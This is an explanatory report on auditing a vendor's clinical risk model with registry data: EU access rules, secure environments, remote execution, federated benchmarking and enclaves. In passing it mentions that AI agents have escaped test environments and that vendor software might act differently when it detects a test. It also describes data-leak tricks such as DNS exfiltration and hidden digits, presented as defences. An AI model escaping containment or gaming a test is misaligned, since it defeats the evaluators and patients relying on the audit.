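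The data holder may have a conflict of interest too. Member states can designate "trusted" data holders, which assess applications for their own data and send the access body a proposed decision. A hospital that uses a model might then assess a request to test that model on its own patients' data. The access body can reject the hospital's proposal, but it would first have to notice the conflict. If the registry in the example belongs to the same health authority that bought the model, someone outside the authority should review any refusal.

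### The contract

The vendor will probably ask to see the findings before anyone else. Its one good reason is that it may spot a mistake, such as an input the registry recorded in the wrong unit. It also has an interest in delaying bad news.

The European Union's regulation requires users to publish their results within 18 months of finishing the work in the secure environment, although the access body can extend this deadline in justified cases. An audit therefore can't be kept entirely confidential. The publication rule doesn't prevent the evaluator from showing the vendor a draft first, as long as the draft contains only anonymous data. But the vendor's engineers may not look at the records unless the permit names them.

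Eighteen months is a long time if the model already determines which patients a doctor calls. The authority could renew the vendor's contract in the meantime. A reasonable contract would send the approved results to the authority and the vendor on the same day, give the vendor perhaps fifteen working days to point out factual errors, and set a publication date that neither can change. The evaluator could publish any remaining disagreement alongside the findings.

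The vendor will also learn about the audit early, because access bodies must publish each application soon after receiving it and each decision within 30 working days. This does little harm in the invented audit, since the vendor has to supply the model. It is a bigger problem for an evaluator who wants to test a model without warning its owner, because the application must explain the intended use in detail. The evaluator should describe the question and the data in the application but leave out the specific test cases.

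The regulation also requires users to tell the access body about any significant finding concerning a person's health, and the data holder may then inform the patient or the patient's doctor, as national law provides. This rule is awkward to apply when evaluating a risk score, because the evaluator is looking for sick people whom the model missed. The contract should state in advance which findings to report, or the evaluator may have to decide this for thousands of people at once.

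Penalties vary widely. Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules* provide for immediate suspension of both the user and the project after a breach. The institution must then submit a report and a plan to prevent a repeat, and Statistics Denmark usually decides within about eight working days of receiving an adequate version. A first careless breach brings no further penalty. A second within two years brings a one-month suspension, and a third brings three months. Deliberate breaches start at three months, and an institution can lose its authorisation if they are repeated.

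Such rules give a university with hundreds of Danish projects a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a company that needs access only once has much less to lose. The European regulation adds fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for extracting personal data from the environment or trying to re-identify people. Access bodies can also exclude a user for up to five years. Late publication does not lead directly to a fine, but an access body could order the evaluator to publish and fine it for disobeying.

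The evaluator, as permit holder, also takes on legal responsibility. While the evaluator works in the secure environment, the regulation treats it as the data controller, the party responsible for the processing under the GDPR, and treats the access body as its processor. A small evaluator should take legal advice before signing, because it may have to answer for a leak that was the fault of the environment's operator.

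### Waiting times and fees

Published waiting times range from days to many months, partly because they measure different things.

| | Statistics Denmark | Findata | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Median 14 days, mean 34 days in 2025 | Median 82 days, fastest 10 days in 2024 | Legal limit of 8 months, or 14 with every extension |
| Start and end | First contact to delivery of data | Application to decision | Complete application to data in the workspace |
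| What counts | Each task, including additions to old projects | Each decision, including amendments to old permits | Each new permit |

The Danish figure makes access look fastest. A typical project involves several tasks, and experienced teams ordering one more register pull the median down. Once both sides had agreed on the data, Statistics Denmark delivered it in a median of three days. In a breakdown covering most tasks, waiting for the user took up about 65% of the total time. Users were also the most common cause of delay in tasks that took more than four months, followed by waits for the health data authority or another register. An evaluator can therefore save weeks by arriving with a clear list of variables.

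The Finnish figures come from Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), which summarises Findata's annual review. Findata made 340 decisions, including 183 amendments and 114 new permits. Quantify, a private company, received five of the new permits, so commercial applicants can get them. The 82 days do not include the time spent collecting and preparing the data afterwards.

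The European limit of eight months covers three stages. The access body has three months to decide, the data holder has another three to send the data, and the access body then has two to make the data available. The access body can extend each of the first two stages by three months and can set a longer period for the last. If the health authority applies through the faster procedure, the total falls to seven months, or eleven with extensions.

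These delays matter more for an audit than for a study of heart disease. If the vendor updates the model twice a year, the version under test may no longer be in use when the evaluator receives the data. The vendor should deposit a copy of that version with the registry on the day of the application, and the permit should cover later versions so that the evaluator can test them on the same file.

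Fees are modest by comparison. One worked example from Statistics Denmark resembles the invented audit: it covers eight datasets on population and hospital care, plus selecting the people to include. Under the price model for existing projects, this would cost a public institution DKK 41,850 (about €5,600) before tax. Statistics Denmark charges new projects by the year. A private evaluator with four data packages and access for four people would pay DKK 25,600 a year (about €3,400), plus DKK 1,400 for each hour of staff time. If the records come from the Danish Health Data Authority, its research service, Forskerservice, also charges private institutions DKK 2,060 an hour.

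In Finland, the worked example in Statistics Finland's *Basic project information* includes €1,600 for a licence to use the data. According to its *Prices of user licences*, Statistics Finland bills for its work on a licence even if it refuses the application. Its *Prices of FIONA remote access* adds €3,000 a year for a project and €500 for each user, so a team of four would pay €5,000 in 2026. The same access will cost €7,000 in 2027. A fairly large Windows machine costs another €2,943 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Findata and the original data holders may charge separately. Kela (2025), for example, set the price of a new research permit at €1,000 for 2026.

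An evaluator with a budget can afford all this. Waiting is more expensive, because the evaluator has to pay a team of four for months while they have nothing to analyse. If a dispute with the vendor stops the work, Statistics Finland can pause the project and keep the data for €1,000 per machine per year.

### Preparing the file

The data holder or the access body now builds the reduced file. Under the European Union's regulation, the evaluator gets anonymised data unless it shows that such data would not answer the question. The evaluator in the invented audit can argue this because it has to check each person's score against what happened to them. If the access body agrees, it supplies pseudonymised records, and only the access body or a trusted third party may keep the key.

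If the access body disagrees, it can offer a table of statistics instead. An evaluator may also ask for such a table from the start and never enter the environment. The access body has three months to assess the request and, where possible, another three to answer it. This is hardly faster than a full permit, and a table is useful only for a first look.

The registry and the evaluator should also plan how the evaluator could later request the diagnoses left out of the first file. In many systems the evaluator would have to apply for an amendment and wait again. Since 2025, Statistics Denmark has approved projects for whole subject areas, and users can order further registers within an area without a new approval. Public institutions can also receive full registers and select the people themselves. This flexibility suits an audit but weakens data minimisation, since people's data could be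 exposed for questions that nobody ends up asking. A better compromise is to approve the diagnoses in the original permit but release them only after the evaluator has shown a gap in the first results.

The file may also lack records that the registry cannot supply, because people in the EU will have the right to opt out of the reuse of their health data without giving a reason. If 5% of adults opt out, the invented file shrinks from 1,000,000 to 950,000 people, which hardly matters by itself. But if 30% of the ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population opt out, the file loses 6,000 of that group's 20,000 members, and the rest may differ from them in health or in trust of doctors. Member states can make exceptions, under strict conditions, for public health bodies and those they commission. Where no exception applies, the registry should at least publish the number of opt-outs in each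 group, if it can do so without identifying anyone.

### Inside the workspace

The evaluator works remotely on a computer inside the environment. The connection carries only keystrokes and mouse movements in and pictures of the desktop out, so the files stay inside. The operator of a well-run environment also turns off the shared clipboard, so that nobody can copy a table there and paste it into an email on their own computer.

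The workspace should have no outbound network connection. UTHPC's *Sensitive data analysis platform*, from the University of Tartu's computing centre, describes a typical design. A firewall isolates the machine completely, and analysts can reach it only through a virtual desktop. They must move files through a storage area that keeps a copy of everything transferred, rather than with ordinary system commands. The data owner must approve anything that leaves.

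The firewall has to block website address lookups, automatic software updates and usage reports as well as the web browser. A program can send data out by looking up the address of a website whose name contains the data in coded form. Whoever controls that name receives the lookup, and the data with it, even if no web page loads.

Every user needs a personal account, as the European Union's regulation requires. A password alone is too easy to steal, so the Danish system always requires a second proof of identity, according to Statistics Denmark. Since December 2025 it has also accepted only email addresses that an authorised institution controls. This helps to end access for people who change jobs, because they lose the address.

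No technical control can stop somebody from photographing the screen. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata* forbid photographs, handwritten copies, and working on trains or in cafés. Users may show their screen only to people with access to the same project, so the evaluator can't show a strange result to the vendor's engineer. The evaluator has to reproduce the problem with made-up records and discuss those instead.

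Computing power also limits what an evaluator can run. The largest standard machine on the Statistics Finland price list has 8 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. That is ample for running a conventional risk score on a million patients quickly, but a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 140 GB just to load.

Even a smaller language model could be too slow. Suppose it reads 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) about each patient, and the machine processes 50 tokens a second. A million patients would take about 463 days. A random sample of 10,000 would take less than five days, but it would include only about 200 people from the ethnic group that makes up 2% of patients, and perhaps ten of those would have had emergency admissions. The evaluator would have to sample small groups more heavily or pay for a bigger machine. Statistics Finland offers one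 with 80 cores for about €72 a day, though availability is limited.

### Bringing in the model and the test code

Files enter and leave the environment through an airlock, a controlled point where staff or software can inspect them. The evaluator needs to bring in its own test code and the vendor's model. *SD Desktop*, from CSC, Finland's national computing centre for science, lets users package extra software as containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. HUS, the Helsinki hospital group, decides case by case whether users may bring their own tools and source code into its environment. The evaluator may also not have a free choice of environment. Aalto University's *Secure operating environment for sensitive data* says applicants must justify using Aalto's environment instead of Kapseli, Findata's own.

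Rules specifically for models are newer. UK LLC (2025), a British environment for data from long-running population studies, lets researchers bring in ready-made or custom models if the application names them and links to the repository that hosts them. The applications team checks that the planned use fits the project, and the data team audits the work regularly. No model may leave the environment, because its weights might contain participants' data.

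These rules suit a research team that downloads an open model and fits it to the data, but they work less well for a commercial audit. A vendor that keeps its model secret has no public repository to link to. UK LLC also forbids researchers to bring in illustrative or training data, including synthetic data, with a model. But an evaluator needs some artificial patients with known scores to check that the model works correctly after installation. The easiest solution would be for the environment's staff to create them inside the environment from a written description, and for the vendor to supply the expected scores on paper. The ban on exports is less of a burden, since the vendor still has the original model and the evaluator needs only the results.

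AI agents under test have left their test environments, so the registry should treat any incoming model as untrusted software. This applies even to a simple risk score, because some model files, including those in Python's common pickle format, can run hidden commands when someone opens them.

For the invented audit, the registry could admit the model in this order:

1. The vendor delivers the model in a container, with a list of its inputs and any software it depends on.
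2. The health authority supplies a digital fingerprint of the version its doctors use, and the registry checks that the delivered file has the same one. (A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code.)
3. Registry staff scan the container and open it in a quarantined machine that holds no patient data.
4. They run it on the artificial patients and compare the scores with the vendor's. If the model tries to connect to the internet, for instance to check its licence, the vendor has to remove that feature.
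5. They run it on the full records in a separate workspace. The model can read the inputs but cannot change them, and it may write only a record code and a number between 0 and 1 for each person.
6. They attach the scores to the evaluator's reduced file and delete the working copy of the model.

This arrangement protects patients because the evaluator never accesses the full records, but the evaluator must trust the registry's staff to run the model properly. It can reduce that dependence by writing the script for the fifth step and reading the record of the run. The fingerprint proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't show whether the vendor's software behaves differently when it detects a test.

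The evaluator's own code needs less scrutiny but should pass through the same airlock. According to Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus' *Upload of external data*, Statistics Denmark must approve any outside data in the project proposal before users upload it. An evaluator who wants to add a list of deprived neighbourhoods, for example, should request it at the start. Late changes can add delays and fees elsewhere too. Statistics Finland charges €90 an hour to install special software and makes changes to a machine only on the Wednesday of the following week.

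### Logs and closing the project

The environment should record who logged in, which files they opened, what they ran and what they tried to take out. The European Union's regulation requires logs that identify the user, and operators must keep access records for at least a year. The logs also protect the evaluator. If the vendor later accuses it of trying fifty comparisons and publishing the worst, the logs can show how many it ran.

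If the operator keeps the logs for only one year, it may delete them before a dispute begins, because the evaluator can take 18 months to publish after its work ends. The contract should require the operator to keep the logs for at least a year after publication. It should also specify who may read them, because they reveal the evaluator's test cases. In the invented audit, neither the vendor nor the authority's purchasing team should have access.

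Evaluators can take results out of the environment only after a check. The Danish and European systems forbid users from taking out records on individuals, and Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results* extend the ban to screenshots and handwritten notes.

When the project ends, the operator closes the accounts and removes the model. Under the European regulation, it must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, but the duration must match the purpose. The evaluator can ask the access body to keep the formula that produced the file. This is worth doing because somebody will want to repeat the audit after the vendor's next major update. With the formula, the access body can make the same selection from current records without having stored the old ones.

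### Signs of a badly run environment

Regular audits of secure environments, including some by outsiders, will be compulsory under the European regulation. In Finland, an environment for this kind of data already has to pass an audit and appear in a national register. But an evaluator can find many faults without waiting for an auditor, and should look for them before the registry loads any data:

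- Two people share a login, or an account still works for somebody who left last year.
- A test program can look up an outside web address.
- Text copied in the workspace can be pasted on the evaluator's own computer.
- Every export request gets approval within seconds, which suggests that nobody opens the files.
- The vendor, or anyone else with a stake in the result, has an administrator's account.
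- Administrators can edit the logs, or no one knows who last read them.
- The file contains columns that the permit does not mention.
- Staff install a vendor's software directly beside the patient records, without trying it elsewhere first.
- The operator has no recent report from an outside security tester, or refuses to discuss what the tester found.
- Routine requests take so long that users have begun to type results into their phones.
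- At the end of a project, nobody will confirm in writing that the data and the model are gone.

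## Sending the test to the data instead of the evaluator

An evaluator inside a trusted research environment can read individual records. Some data holders would rather no outsider did that, however secure the environment is, so they offer remote execution instead. The evaluator sends a program to the data holder, which runs it on the records and returns only approved results.

The evaluator begins with a dummy file that has the same columns as the real one but made-up values. It writes the test program on its own computer, runs it on the dummy file until it works, and submits it. The data holder reviews the program, runs it on the real records on a machine without an internet connection, and checks the results before releasing them. If the evaluator has a follow-up question, it submits another program.

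Remote execution eases the conflict over detail. The registry in the invented audit wanted to keep exact dates and diagnoses out of the evaluator's file. A program can use both without anyone on the evaluator's team seeing them, so the evaluator could check whether the model does worse in winter. But the evaluator can't look at the data when something goes wrong. It has to guess the cause and write another program to test the guess, whereas in a trusted research environment it could trace a strange figure to the rows behind it in minutes.

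### Public code in OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY runs researchers' programs on the patient records of family doctors in England. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the two companies that already store them for the doctors. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford University group that develops the system, does not give researchers large pseudonymised extracts, even inside a secure environment, because it considers pseudonymisation too weak a protection.

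Researchers select patients and variables in a query language called ehrQL, then write the analysis in Python, R or Stata. OpenSAFELY supplies dummy data for testing. According to RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), the dummy values are random rather than synthetic, so they do not imitate the patterns in real records.

OpenSAFELY runs the program on real data only once it is on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The run is automatic, and a public web page lists every job, who requested it and when. The researcher reads the log files and summary tables through a viewer inside the secure environment. At least two trained people check anything the researcher wants to take out, and the code must be public once the researcher shares any results.

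A public list of jobs would be useful in an audit because anyone could count the evaluator's comparisons without asking the operator for its logs. The list would also show the vendor what the evaluator was testing, but that matters less when the test cases are patient records the vendor cannot see. The bigger obstacle is that a vendor will not put a secret model on GitHub, so OpenSAFELY would be better suited to auditing a risk formula that is already public.

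Such an audit could get permission. LMC guidance for family doctors lists clinical audit and service evaluation among the types of study allowed under the current legal directions, which run until 31 March 2027. NHS England must consult the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners about each study.

OpenSAFELY's *Security*, part of the system's documentation, describes four levels of data:

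- Level 1 is the full, identifiable record, open only to the storage company's data staff and the doctors treating the patient.
- Level 2 has the same kind of events under pseudonyms, with approximate locations.
- Level 3 is an extract prepared for one analysis.
- Level 4 consists of the resulting tables, figures and statistical models.

OpenSAFELY's developers and some researchers can see levels 2 and 3 if they have honorary contracts with NHS England and have signed access agreements. Others have clearance only for level 4, to check and redact results. The access to levels 2 and 3 is hard to reconcile with the Bennett Institute's statement that researchers never get "direct, unconstrained access" to patient data, unless the statement is meant to allow direct access with constraints. A registry that copied the design could keep levels 2 and 3 for its own staff and give the evaluator only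 level 4.

Evaluators can also involve people who have not been vetted. Under OpenSAFELY's access rules, a "collaborator" can propose changes to the code and read approved results, but only a "full user" can accept the changes and run the program.

### Fixed commands in DataSHIELD

OpenSAFELY accepts a wide range of programs and relies on publicity and output checks to catch problems. DataSHIELD, a free system whose development began in 2009, instead limits what an analyst can ask. It also works across several institutions at once, which is called federated analysis. *DataSHIELD* (2014), an early technical description, reports the system's use on ten datasets in eight European countries.

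*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the analyst types commands in a restricted version of R, a statistics language. It has no command to print the data, and its regression results leave out each person's predicted value. Every command goes to all the sites, where software checks that it is on the permitted list. An "assign" command creates something on the site's server, such as a new column, and returns only a status message. An "aggregate" command returns a summary if it passes the site's checks.

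By default, a site will not return a table if any non-empty cell represents fewer than three people. It also will not fit a regression if the number of unknown quantities exceeds 33% of the number of records. The analyst can see these limits, but only the data holder can change them.

Many analyses give exactly the same answer as they would on one merged file. Suppose that the evaluator wants to check calibration across several hospitals. It can fit a logistic regression with two unknowns, an intercept and a slope, that relates the model's predictions to actual admissions. Call the pair $\theta$. The software starts from a guess and improves it with

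$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \Big(\sum_k I_k\Big)^{-1} \sum_k s_k.$$

Here $s_k$ describes how the fit at hospital $k$ would improve or worsen if $\theta$ changed slightly, and $I_k$ describes how sharply the fit curves around that point. Each hospital calculates both from its own patients and sends five numbers, two for $s_k$ and three for $I_k$. The sums across hospitals equal the values a merged file would give. The hospitals repeat the calculation with the new $\theta$ until $\theta$ stops changing.

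Other analyses are harder to divide among sites. To study how soon people go into hospital, epidemiologists often use a Cox model, which compares each person admitted with everybody still at risk then. Running this model across several sites means sharing some information about individuals. In *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues (2026) avoid this by dividing the follow-up period into intervals and assuming a constant rate of events within each. Narrower intervals generally bring the result closer to the Cox model's, but the software blocks the analysis if any interval at any site has too few events.

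An evaluator cannot bring its own program or the vendor's model into DataSHIELD. Each site would have to run the model separately and add the scores to its data as a column. The evaluator could then use DataSHIELD's fixed commands for most of the comparisons in the invented audit.

### Request and approval in PySyft

PySyft is open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, which promotes it for auditing AI systems. The evaluator can write almost anything in ordinary Python, but the data holder decides whether to approve each request.

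OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* demonstrates this on a log of a language model's answers. The owner loads the real log onto a server together with a mock version of the same size and structure. The auditor downloads the mock log, writes a function that scores the answers for toxicity, and limits it to a single use on that dataset. The owner reads the code, runs it on the real log, and makes the result available to the auditor.

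The data holder can also limit how much the answers reveal in total. A UK government case study, *OpenMined*, describes a deployment that used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change a published result. The data holder set a "privacy budget", and PySyft enforced it automatically. Each answer uses up some of the budget, and the evaluator gets no more answers once it is gone.

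This workflow gives the data owner a lot of power over the audit. In the tutorial, the owner sees the real result before deciding whether to release it, so an owner who dislikes the result could reject the request and blame the code. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that in every PySyft deployment up to then, including those at social media and AI companies, the owner could refuse any question. They suggest legislation to make owners comply with important research.

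OpenMined also acknowledges that in the simplest setup the auditor has to trust the owner to load the genuine data. The registry in the invented audit has less to gain from cheating than the vendor, but it may belong to the same authority that bought the model. The contract should require the registry to approve or reject the code before anyone sees a real result, and to give a written reason if it later withholds a result. The evaluator can also request a few totals, such as the year's emergency admissions, to compare with published statistics.

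### Sending the model to the hospitals

If the records are in many hospitals, the evaluator can send each one a copy of the model and the test. MedPerf, a platform from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, does this for medical AI. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients' records and returns only performance figures.

Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, argue that testing a model at hospitals is much safer for patients than training one across them, because performance figures contain far less information than updates to a model's weights. The hospital also doesn't need a network connection during the test, which makes it easier to establish exactly what information leaves. The model's owner takes on more risk, since dozens of hospitals may have a copy of the model.

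The organisers of the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. The models outline brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models worked well on average in the 2022 round but did worse at some institutions. Even the top-ranked model failed on some patients. The researchers concluded that such models may need adapting to each hospital before widespread use.

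More recent tests have found similar differences. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model in the FeTS work was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. MedPerf can now also run in hardware that hides the model from the hospital. MLCommons describes another FeTS study that trained a tumour model on more than 10,000 MRI exams from over 35 institutions, then validated it at about ten academic centres.

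An older example from breast screening is the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016 and 2017, in which 126 teams submitted programs that the organisers ran on images the teams could not see. The organisers used 144,231 examinations from the United States for training and testing, then tested the programs on another 166,578 from Sweden. Schaffter and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*.

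When set to find as many cancers as the radiologists did, the best program correctly cleared 66.2% of the American examinations without cancer, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. In Sweden the figures were 81.2% and 98.5%. Combining the best programs with the American radiologists' judgements raised the radiologists' figure from 90.5% to 92.0%.

These results are weak evidence of how current software performs. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), which covered 115,973 cases at five screening services, an AI system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54. The system also recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. But results still vary with the equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found considerably worse performance on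 Philips machines than on Siemens and GE machines.

Sweden's VAI-B platform tests commercial breast-screening software differently, by moving the images to a neutral place. *VAI-B* (Cossío, Schurz and colleagues, 2023) explains that hospitals pseudonymise the images and upload them to a private cloud run by the company Collective Minds. The vendors help install their software there beforehand and lose access once it starts processing images. The scores then go to the Karolinska Institute, where researchers can compare them with radiologists' decisions and the national breast cancer register. The cancer outcomes never enter the cloud, so a vendor's program cannot look them up.

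The pilot involved three regions and three vendors' systems. The abstract gives 105,706 processed examinations, but the detailed account lists scores for only 35,575. Each system took 10 to 15 seconds per examination, so one machine would need 12 to 18 days to process all 105,706, though the cloud can divide that work among many machines. Cossío and colleagues did not report how accurate the systems were, so the pilot is evidence only that hospitals and vendors will accept such an arrangement.

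The results of any test across several hospitals depend on how long researchers wait for a diagnosis. If they count only cancers diagnosed within three months of screening, most will be ones the radiologists noticed. If they wait three years, some of the cancers may not have existed when the hospital took the image. The hospitals have to agree on the waiting time before they run the test.

### One figure from three hospitals

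Suppose the records of the 50,000 people in the invented region who had an emergency admission are split among three hospitals, which refuse to merge their databases. The evaluator wants to measure the model's sensitivity, the share of these people to whom the model had given a risk of 10% or more. Sensitivity concerns only people who were admitted, so the hospitals' records are enough if they include the model's inputs from before the admission. Calculating the false omission rate would also require records of people who were not admitted.

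The hospitals agree on the cutoff, the twelve-month window and the definition of an emergency. A patient who went to two hospitals would count twice, so the health authority tells each hospital which patients to leave out. Each hospital checks that it has the right version of the model and tries it on a few artificial patients with known scores. It then runs the model on its real patients and returns two numbers.

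| Hospital | Flagged by the model (true positives) | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17,500 | 7,500 | 70% |
| B | 13,000 | 7,000 | 65% |
| C | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| All three | 32,500 | 17,500 | 65% |

The evaluator adds up the counts:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{17{,}500 + 13{,}000 + 2{,}000}{25{,}000 + 20{,}000 + 5{,}000} = 65\%.$$

A merged file would give the same figure, but averaging the three percentages would give 58%, because the smallest hospital would count as much as the largest. The evaluator should also publish the separate figures, since the total doesn't show that the model misses three out of five patients at hospital C.

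Small groups are more difficult. Take people over 85 in the ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population. Suppose the model flagged 6 and missed 4 at hospital A, flagged 5 and missed 4 at B, and flagged 2 and missed 3 at C. Its sensitivity for the group is 13 out of 24, or 54%. With DataSHIELD's default settings, hospital C would return nothing because one of its counts is below three. The evaluator would then get 11 out of 19, or 58%, because the result would exclude the hospital where the model does worst.

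The hospitals can get around this by disguising their counts. Hospitals A and C secretly agree on a random number, say 731. Hospital C adds it and reports 733 instead of 2, and hospital A subtracts it and reports −725 instead of 6. With hospital B's 5, the total is still 13. This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation, which OpenMined mentions as an alternative to special hardware. But the evaluator can no longer compare the hospitals for this group, and cannot tell if one of them reports a false number.

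### Results that contain hidden records

A dishonest program can hide a record inside an ordinary-looking statistic. In a reported sensitivity of 0.650193104172, for example, the digits after 0.650 could be a birth year (1931), a month (04) and a diagnosis group (172). Testing the program on dummy data may not expose this, because made-up records are easy to recognise and the program could behave differently on them.

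The best defence is to fix the form of the results in advance. In the three-hospital test, the program is allowed to return only two whole numbers. The form of error messages needs to be fixed too, because a program that stops with "cannot read 14/04/1931" may have revealed a date of birth.

Leaks can also be accidental. Avraam, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Statement*, report that an early DataSHIELD command for handling categories printed every value if an analyst applied it to a continuous measurement. The developers fixed the command, but Avraam and colleagues warn that a leak requiring only one command looks like normal work in the logs, so data holders can't rely on finding it afterwards.

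### Harmless questions that add up

An evaluator could ask how many of the 812 elderly people in a district had an emergency admission, then ask the same about the 811 who were not born in April 1931. Both answers would pass a minimum-size rule, but if they are 96 and 95, the evaluator learns that the one person born that month had an emergency admission.

Longer sequences of commands can reveal more. In 2022, researchers at Helmholtz Munich and the University of Bonn described one that could reconstruct individual values through DataSHIELD. Data holders can switch off the commands used in known attacks, but the default setting leaves on the commands that allow the subtraction trick. A stricter setting blocks them but also stops the evaluator from defining its own subgroups. An audit depends on subgroups, so the registry would have to prepare them beforehand.

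DataSHIELD's other defence is a permanent log of every command, which only the data holder can read. A sequence of queries is recognisable in the log, and in 2025 the developers were working on software to block such sequences as they happen. Svennblad and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe detection through the log files. Even a good detector could miss two people who each run one of the queries and compare results later.

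A privacy budget can stop them too, if the data holder applies one budget to all users together, but the noise it requires affects small groups most. An error of three people barely changes a count of 32,500 true positives, but it could turn 13 out of 24 into 10 or 16, putting the measured sensitivity anywhere from 42% to 67%.

### Code that reviewers cannot understand

Registry staff can read a fifty-line script that counts flagged and missed patients, but they can't predict what a neural network will do by reading its weights. The software packaged with the network may also contain thousands of files written by other people. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for problems but doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked.

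The registry can reduce what its staff need to understand by again running the model in a separate workspace that releases only the scores. A short script then compares the scores with the admissions, and staff check every line of the script. The evaluator should keep each script simple, even if that means submitting several.

When evaluators can run only certain commands, data holders have to trust that whoever wrote those commands considered how they might disclose sensitive data. DataSHIELD's users have contributed more than 20 extra packages, and Avraam and colleagues said in 2025 that the community was still working on a formal process for auditing these contributions.

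### Errors that nobody can diagnose

Suppose hospital C records a missing blood pressure as 999. The dummy file contains only plausible values, so the test runs without errors on the evaluator's computer. On the real records, the model treats 999 as a dangerous reading and flags nearly everyone. Its sensitivity there rises to 95%, and the evaluator mistakenly reports that the model works well.

Random dummy data help find misspelt column names and crashes, but they would rarely expose this kind of mistake. Synthetic data can do better because they imitate real patterns. *dsSynthetic* (2022) provides them for DataSHIELD users, who find code harder to write and debug when they can't see the data. Synthetic records can mislead an audit about gaps between groups, but that matters less here because the evaluator uses them only to write the test and gets the results from real records.

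A generator that fits its records too closely can reproduce an unusual patient, so Avraam and colleagues are too confident when they say that such synthetic data cannot be used to disclose original individual-level information. The registry should check the file before releasing it. An easier option is for staff to add known faults to a random file, such as blanks, duplicates, impossible dates and the number 999. The evaluator should also ask each hospital how many missing and impossible values each input has before requesting any results.

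Some faults will still appear only on the real system. OpenSAFELY lets its developers connect to the live system to investigate them, and logs what they do. MedPerf's early users complained that its minimal error records made debugging harder, but fuller ones could expose patients' details. *MOLGENIS Armadillo* (2024) points out that when institutions run an analysis separately, each has to fix its own errors. The evaluator should therefore budget for an analyst at each of the three hospitals who can open the records and explain a fault without quoting them.

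## Keeping the model secret as well as the data

Testing a vendor's model on patients' records requires putting both on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy them. The airlock procedure and MedPerf protect the records, but they require the vendor to hand over its model. A vendor might agree to that for a simple risk score but refuse for a large language model it has invested heavily in. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no leading company that has given an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of its model just so that a benchmark could stay secret.

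### Sending records to a hosted model

Many vendors offer their models only over the internet. The customer sends each record to the vendor's servers, which return an answer, so the vendor receives every record used in a test. Testing on the whole registry would give it the medical histories of a million people. The registry can't make those records much safer by removing detail, because that would change the scores. Four ordinary facts were enough to single out about 90% of the registry's adults, and the model's inputs probably contain many more.

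The usual protection is a contract in which the vendor promises to delete the records after processing them and not to train on them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend non-disclosure terms with clear penalties and deadlines, provided that whistleblowers remain protected. Such terms give the registry a legal claim if the vendor breaks them. But the registry must first discover the breach, and it can't do so by testing the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that outside tests cannot establish whether a provider followed the agreed training procedure, or even whether it is serving the agreed model.

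A promise to delete records also leaves them exposed during processing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on an ordinary server, anyone with enough control over the machine can read the prompts, the answers and the model in memory. A vendor can also break its promise by accident, for example if an engineer turns on detailed logging to trace a fault and the logs later end up in a training set. Trask and colleagues worry about leaks of this kind, and cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 language models. This suggests that developers don't reliably keep test material out of their training data, though it doesn't show that companies break contracts, because many benchmarks are public.

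### How enclaves and attestation work

A secure enclave is hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read, even while a program is running in it. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The vendor and the registry can therefore send their secrets to a computer that neither owns.

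Neither should send anything before it knows which program is waiting there. It finds out through attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of exactly which program is running. Following the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the invented audit would go like this:

1. The registry, the vendor and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, scores the records and returns the scores to the registry alone.
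2. Each of them builds the program from its source code and calculates its fingerprint. The build has to be reproducible, which means that the same source always gives exactly the same file.
3. A cloud company starts the program in an enclave. As each layer of software loads, the system records that layer's fingerprint.
4. The registry sends the enclave a fresh random number. It gets back a report containing that number, the fingerprints and a public key that the enclave has just created. The chip signs the report with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
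5. The registry checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the fingerprints against its own. The random number shows that nobody has reused an old report. The vendor makes the same checks with a number of its own.
6. If everything matches, the registry encrypts the records and the vendor encrypts the model so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
7. The program runs, sends the scores to the registry and shuts down.

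The agreed software has to be locked down as well. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the registry had checked the report.

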